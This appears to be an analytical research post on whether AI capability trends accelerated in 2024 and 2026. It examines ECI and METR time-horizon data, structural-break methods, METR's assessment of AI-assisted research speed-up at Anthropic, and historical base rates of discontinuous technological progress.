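| Faster growth in training compute, around 2010 | Still continuing in 2025 | About 6 years of data |
| Slower growth among large AI models, after 2015 | Did not last | 8 or 9 years |

Much of the delay in detecting faster trends arose because nobody had collected the data needed to measure them. Using only the 20 systems in their data from 2010 to 2016, Sevilla and colleagues get a doubling time for compute of 5.3 months, with a range of 3.9 to 8.5, far shorter than the old 17 to 29 months. The evidence for a faster trend existed by 2016, but Amodei and Hernandez did not publish the first estimate until 2018. For chips, Byrne and colleagues credit Jorgenson with bringing the faster technology cycle to economists' attention in 2001, the year the unusually fast price declines ended.

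The two lasting changes were in physical quantities, namely chip feature size and the number of operations in a training run. Most of the changes that reversed were in prices or costs, where a shortage, a change in markups or a switch of method can look like a new rate of progress. This suggests checking a price break against an engineering measure before accepting it. Four well-known cases are too few to show how often breaks last. A broader sample, such as the historical survey by the research group AI Impacts, is a better basis for estimating that.

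A large jump also does not seem to predict a long-lasting break. The sequencing jump was by far the largest of these changes relative to earlier noise, but the fast progress that followed ended within three years. The acceleration in training compute began with no visible jump and has lasted at least fifteen years.

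## Did AI progress change regime in 2024?

Several measures of AI performance seemed to rise faster in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The two main measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both series are short, and how they are built affects how far we can trust an apparent change in their trends.

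### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is a poor record of long-run progress, because models soon approach full marks. The ECI therefore joins many benchmarks together, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when C equals D. If α is 1, it scores 73% when C is one unit higher than D and 88% when C is two units higher. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. In the paper, there were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

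The zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so the ECI is already a kind of log scale, and its drift is measured in points per year.

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks. For each AI model, it then fits a logistic curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, measured as the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. As Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026), this is nearly the same formula as the ECI's, with the log of task length as the difficulty.

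Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict the log of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. On the current ECI scale, their equation implies about 4.5 points for each doubling of the horizon. Because the two measures are so closely related, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first tested for a speed-up with models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new high on the ECI when released, and fitted a line with one bend to their scores. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty.

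| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The same method dated a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024.

Adding the bend reduces the sum of squared errors by about 42%. The broken line still has a better BIC, which penalizes the extra parameters, and Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. If we start from the 2% chance of a break per year assumed earlier, or about 8% over four years, this factor raises the probability of a break to 33%. The broken line also had a better BIC in about 80% of the resampled data sets.

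Ho and colleagues had used a similar method and also placed the bend in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. They then tested the method on artificial data with moderate noise. It usually detected a real doubling of the slope within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a positive result would therefore multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6. The ratio in the real data was just below the threshold of 2 for a positive result. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

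### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it judges each curve by how well it predicts the results of models not yet included in the fit. It compares eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the log of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

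| Curve | What happens to the yearly rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Never changes |
| Reasoning split | Has one value for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | Changes once, or never if BIC prefers a straight line |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
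| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fits the curves to data up to June 2024 and measures their errors on later models. It then adds one more observation and repeats the process. It selects the curve with the lowest average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose this six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead to be useful and working with short records.

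Epoch AI then checks how secure each win is by dropping one observation at a time. A curve is included in the "best-performing" set if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique and does not treat it as a formal significance test.

There was strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the reasoning split performed best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, so this curve combines a one-off jump with a drift break. For any single measure, though, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

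The reasoning split has an advantage over the broken line because it does not require estimating a break date. Each model is labeled using knowledge of how it works. But analysts chose this split after seeing that reasoning models had done well. Perron's choice of 1929 and 1973 as break dates for economic output raised the same problem.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so there was little chance of detecting a change.

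The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, or training by rewarding success. Progress in other fields, such as writing or legal judgement, may not have sped up as much.

### What happens when the series contains only records

A series of record-setting models is not a random walk, because it leaves out any model that does worse than its predecessors and so never falls. Its points also fall on irregular dates. We can see the effect by taking the best ECI available on 15 March each year.

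| Year ending 15 March | Rise in the best ECI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | 16.2 |
| 2026 | 15.9 |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's December 2025 data and the others from its September 2026 data. Testing yearly changes was the safe method for a random walk. Doing that here, by comparing the first two years with the last two, gives a p-value of 7%, even if we treat the dividing date as fixed in advance. The result also depends heavily on the start date. GPT-3.5 is dated 15 March 2022, so starting one day earlier would raise the first figure from 7.2 to 15.8 and remove most of the contrast.

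As with training compute, fitting lines to the levels is less risky here than for a random walk, because each point is a separate model. But an unusually good or overrated model can hold the record for a long time. GPT-4 held it from March 2023 until the end of February 2024, with a score about three points above the trend for non-reasoning models. This made progress over the next year look slow and the acceleration that followed look larger.

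Releasing more models also tends to raise the record score, even if the models are no better on average, but this effect is probably too small to explain the faster progress. If scores had a standard deviation of three points, the best of twenty models would typically score only about two points higher than the best of five. That gain would also happen only once, whereas the faster progress has continued.

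Epoch AI tried to remove these distortions by preparing the data in four ways. One version used only records. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two used daily values, so that a month with many releases would not count for more than a month with few. One of these held the record flat between releases, and the other drew a straight line between them. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

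None of this adds evidence about the years before 2024. Four of the 17 records in the first analysis date from a 14-week period in 2021 and 2022, and Epoch AI warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Epoch AI's newest page leaves those years out and gives an old rate of about 6 points a year, compared with 8.3 in the first analysis. The estimated slope ratio depends heavily on this uncertain old rate.

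### Why does the bend come before the first reasoning model?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That was five months after the estimated bend, and the 90% range for the bend ends in August. Reasoning models therefore seem to have come too late to be the cause.

Part of the answer is that the broken line has to be continuous, so it cannot jump. If progress jumps in September and then continues at a faster rate, the best-fitting continuous line gets steeper before September. For example, on Epoch AI's newest page, the trend line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models on 12 September 2024. The two lines would meet in February 2024 if extended backward, before any reasoning model existed.

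Refitting the 17 original records supports this explanation. Separate lines before and after 12 September give a sum of squared errors of 133, compared with 138 for the broken line. Both models have four parameters, counting the broken line's estimated break date. Allowing a jump lowers the estimated later rate from 15.5 to 13.5 points a year, so some of the faster drift in the broken-line fit was due to the jump.

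The date is also imprecise. Fixing the bend at 12 September raises the broken line's squared error by only 15%, which corresponds to odds of about three to one against that date. One record seems to be misdated. The first analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch AI's newer table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Replacing that record with the next one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would move the bend to mid-May.

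But non-reasoning models also sped up. Their best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus was released in February 2024, and by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's straight line for these models therefore fits poorly. GPT-4 is above the line, the next five record-setting models are below it, and the last four are above it.

The time horizons of reasoning and non-reasoning models also overlap. In the data Epoch AI used, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview.

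GPT-4's early lead may explain some of this pattern by making progress in the following year look slower than it was. New training methods may also have improved models before developers released any that reasoned at length. Epoch AI acknowledges that its label is imperfect, because heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months. The timing fits this group of changes better than it fits visible reasoning alone, but benchmark scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

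### Did the tests change instead of the models?

Lewis argues that both bends could come from the benchmarks. Suppose a model's chance of completing one step of a task rises from 90% to 95%. Its score rises by five percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 35% to 60% on tasks that require ten successful steps in a row. A test suite that moves from short tasks to long ones can therefore show faster progress even if the underlying skill improves steadily.

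METR's suite contains both kinds of task. About the easiest quarter are single software actions from a set called SWAA, and most of the others are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. Lewis found that the models' total score began to rise faster after passing about 25%, where the short tasks run out. He also points out that, oddly, changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. This happens because a single logistic curve is fitted to both kinds of task. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and without them it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

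For the ECI, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward had about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ratio rose to about 2 when he turned off a setting that holds these estimates down. The ECI formula allows for differences in discrimination, but the correction is reliable only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Many of the new benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have shifted toward the skills reasoning models are best at.

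This would explain why the two measures bend at about the same time. It might also explain why WeirdML V2 is an exception, since it is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination. Lewis thought the mathematics index, which mixes one older benchmark with newer ones, seemed to bend less than the ECI, as we would expect if his account is right.

He calls the argument far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may look more discriminating because most of the tested models are recent and older benchmarks are too easy to separate them. The formula may also have properly corrected for the difference. WeirdML V2 is weak evidence either way, because its unusual conditions and short record could also explain why it shows no bend.

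OpenAI's o1 and Google's non-reasoning Gemini 2.0 Flash came out within a week of each other in December 2024. o1 scored 142.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2. Since they were released so close together, a general drift in the tests over the years would not explain this gap, but a set of tests that favours reasoning could exaggerate it.

Years of further fast progress on the same measures would not refute Lewis, because a permanent change in the tests could permanently raise the measured rate. A better check would be to give one fixed set of tasks to models from before and after 2024, with enough easy and hard tasks that no model scores near zero or full marks. Epoch AI says the lack of benchmarks covering such a wide range of difficulty is the main limit on its analysis.

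### What has happened since

The scores of record-setting reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's newest page, which uses data from 1 September 2026. The models typically deviate from this trend by about 1.2 points, or one month of progress.

If we accept the scale, this makes a one-off jump alone an unlikely explanation. Extending the non-reasoning line past September 2024 gives a score of about 144 by June 2026, while the reasoning line stood at 162. The original jump accounts for 4.7 points of this 18-point gap, and faster drift accounts for the other 13.5. However, the comparison depends on the non-reasoning line, which fits poorly. If the old rate was 11 points a year, as it was for non-reasoning models after February 2024, much of the increase in drift happened before reasoning models arrived.

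The new data do not yet rule out smooth acceleration, in which case 2024 would not mark a change of regime. To rise evenly from about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models to 14 among reasoning models, the rate of progress would have to increase by 5 to 6 points a year, every year. A quadratic curve fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models puts this increase at 2.6, with a standard error of 2.5. That estimate is consistent with both a constant rate since September 2024 and a rate that has been rising all along.

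Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, set the latest record in the data with a score of 162.5. By late August the trend line had reached 165, with a 90% range of 162 to 171 for the next record-setting model. Twelve weeks without a new record does not indicate a slowdown, since the reasoning models went fifteen weeks without one in early 2025. The table does not include Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the apparent jump of 2026.

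## Was the jump of 2026 a one-off or the start of a faster trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its system card, the technical report that comes with a new model. The card included scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates the AECI partly from internal benchmarks, so a point on it is not the same size as a point on the public index. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had stayed close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored far above it.

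Anthropic expressed the change as a slope ratio, the rate of progress after a chosen breakpoint divided by the rate before it. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the same scores but the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), the rate rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

### Why the two ratios were so far apart

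Later in April, Anthropic put the old rate at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old line, which is about five months of progress. Suppose the faster rate began T years before Mythos Preview, at a point on the old line. The 5.8 extra points then have to accumulate in T years, so

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × T)

| Assumed start of the faster rate | T | Slope ratio | Effect of a one-point error in the score |
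|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.44 |

Anthropic fitted both lines to the scores, so its ratios differ a little from these, but they vary for the same reason. The closer the assumed break is to the jump, the faster the new rate has to be. A break one week before the announcement would give a ratio of about 23.

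Mythos Preview is the only record-setting model that came after Opus 4.6. A new trend line and a one-off jump of 5.8 points followed by the old rate can both fit that single point exactly. We therefore can't tell from this point which explanation is right, which is the most extreme form of the end-of-sample problem.

An unusually lucky model is a less likely explanation. Eight models defined the old line. If they came at even intervals and scattered around the line by about 1.2 points, as record-setting models do on the public index, the next model would have about a 0.4% chance of landing at least 5.8 points above it. Any of the nine models could have been the surprise, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 4%. These odds are rough because the public index uses a different scale.

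### Opus 4.7 and the old line

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 1.0 point above the old line, a gap Anthropic considered within the line's error bars. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not count toward the slope ratio.

If Anthropic's pace had doubled at Opus 4.5, a typical model in mid-April would have been about 5.3 points above the old line. If it had doubled at Opus 4.6, the model would have been 2.6 points above. A result 1.0 point above the line is hard to reconcile with a doubling at Opus 4.5, but because the noise is more than a point, it is weak evidence for or against a doubling at Opus 4.6.

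Opus 4.7 is also smaller than Mythos Preview, which, according to leaked information, belonged to a new tier above Opus. The old trend line was based on models of Opus size or smaller. Opus 4.7 is therefore the better guide to how fast models of a given size were improving, and that pace had apparently not changed much. The comparison would be misleading if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 partly on the outputs of Mythos Preview (distillation). Opus 4.7 might then have stayed on the old line only because the larger model existed.

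Opus 4.7 also could not show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had probably used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, but it must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before that internal use began.

### A larger model or faster research?

In the spring of 2026, a one-off jump was a reasonable explanation. Anthropic had trained a larger kind of model, and a developer can move up a size only occasionally. If the jump was a one-off, later models would stay about six points above the old line and improve at the old rate. But the evidence that size explained the jump was thin. One estimate put the training run at about 10²⁷ operations, which would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend, though possibly above Anthropic's own. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research and gave no details.

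The case for a lasting change in drift rested on how Anthropic's staff were using the models. In an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, they estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would be worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay judged a gain that large very unlikely.

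Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He gave this as his own opinion and said that colleagues disagreed.

People could agree on the productivity gain and still disagree about how much faster the models were improving, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic thought productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold gain would raise the pace by 75%. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figure implies that a fourfold gain would raise the pace by only about 30%.

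The same difficulty arose with hacking tasks in May, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found its newest results above the earlier trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute judged it too early to tell whether a faster trend had begun.

### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

METR published much better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and seen benchmark scores for unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. METR therefore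 had a full year after the suspected break to study, whereas Anthropic had only a few months in April.

METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April with a break at Opus 4.5. The ratio of 4.3 did not last, since 67 points a year from February would have added about 46 points by mid-October, compared with about 20 on METR's line.

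The estimated speed-up depends more on the choice of method than its interval suggests. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. METR's overall judgement was that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

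METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If the contributions add up, a pace that had doubled would be only 1.2 times the old one without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so AI may have sustained a speed-up that started largely for other reasons.

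Outsiders cannot check much of this judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's table of what it could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

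There are reasons to take METR's verdict seriously despite the redactions. METR took no payment, and it had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute. Its findings also contradicted what Anthropic had published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

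### How much of the 1.9 is the jump?

A one-off jump alone now looks unlikely. METR's line since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, so after a year it is about 14 points above the old line. A jump the size of Mythos Preview's would have left Anthropic only about six points above the old line.

The unreleased models are important to this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate. Adding the internal models rules that out, in his view, and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The comparison depends on dating all the models the same way. If some dates marked the end of training and others a release two months later, the mismatch would amount to almost five points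 at the new rate.

METR's result also changes how to interpret Mythos Preview. A line rising at the new rate from mid-October would have been six or seven points above the old one by early April, about where Mythos Preview stood. If the drift did change, Mythos Preview was on trend and Opus 4.7 was the exception. The match is partly circular, because Mythos Preview helped determine the new line.

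A jump could still account for some of the higher slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new rate. This fit matched the scores well and gave a slope ratio of 1.63. The ratio was 1.69 when the new rate began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. These are one forum user's fits, made with an AI model's help, but allowing a jump also lowered the estimate of the later rate for the 2024 bend.

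METR's statement about compute doesn't necessarily rule out a one-off jump. dprkay first took it as METR's reason for not fitting one, then noticed that it might mean only that training compute had not started doubling faster. A larger model could have raised the level once while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

dprkay also separated the models by size. Leaving out the Mythos models, the recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The smaller models have therefore made up the ground that Opus 4.7 seemed to have lost, and Opus 5.5 is close to the Mythos line. This weakens the evidence that Opus 4.7 provided in April, though less than the slope suggests. A smaller model that learns from a larger one can improve very quickly until it catches up, so 34.8 points a year cannot continue unless the Mythos models speed up as well.

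The scatter is still large enough to matter. Two internal models differ from public models with the same dates by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but he also lists noise as a possible explanation for the whole pattern.

### Speeding up or catching up?

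The ratio was 1.4 for all developers, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic, which raises a different doubt. METR suggested two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also said it might be overestimating the acceleration, for reasons that include unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025.

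nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, proposed a specific reason for the slow start. In the public index, the bend of 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose models then set most of the records. Anthropic's models show no bend that year. They show one in late 2025, also roughly a doubling, with a fairly straight line on either side. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier has not sped up twice to four times its original rate. The post asks why Anthropic's break should not be the same improvement that OpenAI had made earlier, namely large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

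The public index partly supports this argument because its record-setting models have followed a single trend line since September 2024. But public scores leave out the unreleased models, and similar breaks can have different causes. Anthropic could have begun to catch up in late 2025 through better reinforcement learning, then kept its pace in 2026 through AI assistance. METR's view of how the causes changed over time is compatible with that sequence.

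Total growth can accelerate when a faster-growing company overtakes the leader, even if neither company's own growth rate changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing as fast once it makes up most of the total. The same question applies to the capability frontier now that Anthropic has caught up.

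Faster growth in spending is another possible explanation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks much of the acceleration was catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but that is only one of those inputs. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as a cause, by dprkay's count, and one favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

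### Would a faster pace feed on itself?

If AI assistance is the main cause, the faster pace might not be steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it could compound. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument begins with how much faster researchers must be working for progress to double:

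1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on a log scale their growth rates add. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. The factor is 3 if efficiency supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
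2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and their effects multiply, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour then has to rise by the square of the factor in step 1, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary gain is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

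Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This fits Cotra's estimate, but METR said such self-reports are hard to interpret. If the polls are comparable, the reported gain has also tripled since April, when it was fourfold, but the slope of the AECI has not changed as obviously.

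The third step implies that AI assistance must keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace, because Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. Progress slows if that assistance stops growing, but accelerates further if it grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Better models then provide still more assistance. Cotra calls further acceleration a reasonable default and says that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If experiments are limited mainly by compute, even very fast researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

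METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It also said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data came in, and it was not confident in its current view. Cost may be one limit. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that daily spending on AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings would be affordable.

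Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what the models can do in practice. On real tasks inside Google, models succeeded 80% of the time when the task took a person about nine minutes. The equivalent figure at OpenAI was about 16 minutes after Naam's adjustments. Estimates based on ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Such a gap can exist at any rate of progress, so it is not by itself evidence against an acceleration. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

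None of these figures come from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. They also measure work that a model completes alone, whereas METR heard that Anthropic's gains came mainly from models assisting people. This difference helps to explain why thezvi and Naam reach opposite conclusions about *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. thezvi compares the speed-up in research and finds that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the length of tasks that AI can complete and finds that the scenario's figure is more than a hundred times too high.

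### What each reading predicts for 2027

The table extends each reading by one year from October 2026, using an old rate of about 15 points a year. In the last row, the rate rises smoothly from 29 points a year to 58. That rise only illustrates compounding, and Cotra's extrapolation is steeper.

| Reading | AECI gain after 6 months | After 12 months | What should happen at other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
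| Single jump, old rate resumes | 8 | 15 | Nothing in particular |
| Lasting step to a faster pace | 12–14 | 25–29 | No second speed-up where reasoning models already brought one |
| Loop that keeps accelerating | 17 | 42 | A new speed-up wherever AI does much of the research |

Estimates of a lasting step range from dprkay's ratio of 1.63 to METR's 1.9. With errors of one or two points per model, a return to the old rate should be visible by the spring of 2027. Telling a steady pace from an accelerating one will probably take most of the year, since the two differ by only three to five points after six months. Todd expects the answer to matter soon. In his extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by thezvi, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

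A slowdown would not necessarily rule out the loop. In September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. If companies do so, the AECI could return to its old rate even though AI had made faster progress possible. Data on research productivity would then be better evidence about the loop than the scores of finished models.

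The scores may also become less reliable. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which tends to hide further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update on public models, includes in its full title the words "are getting harder to measure". McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". To tell a lasting step from a loop, outsiders would need that analysis to include the dated scores of the internal models and the algorithmic measures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

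## How does the answer change the base rate of sudden AI progress?

Forecasters often start estimating the chance of a sudden leap in AI from how often other technologies have leapt. The main attempt to count such leaps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, and finds 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress.

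### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public bounty. Discover magazine reported that the bounty paid $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for historical data on each technology and dropped many for which they found none.

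AI Impacts measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of at least ten years moderate and those of at least a hundred years large.

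Many old records are so sparse or uneven that a point far above the trend is not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it robust if it did. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can move several measures. Ten events caused a robust jump of more than a century of progress, five caused only smaller robust jumps, and the other 48 departed from trends too unclear for that to mean much.

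The table lists the ten large robust events, using AI Impacts' figures.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress | New record as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 4.8 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 6 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,080 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,330 | 78 |
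| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

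The last two columns often rank the jumps differently. The pyramid was less than five times as tall as any earlier structure, but it counts as more years of progress than the atomic bomb because structures had grown by only a few metres in several thousand years.

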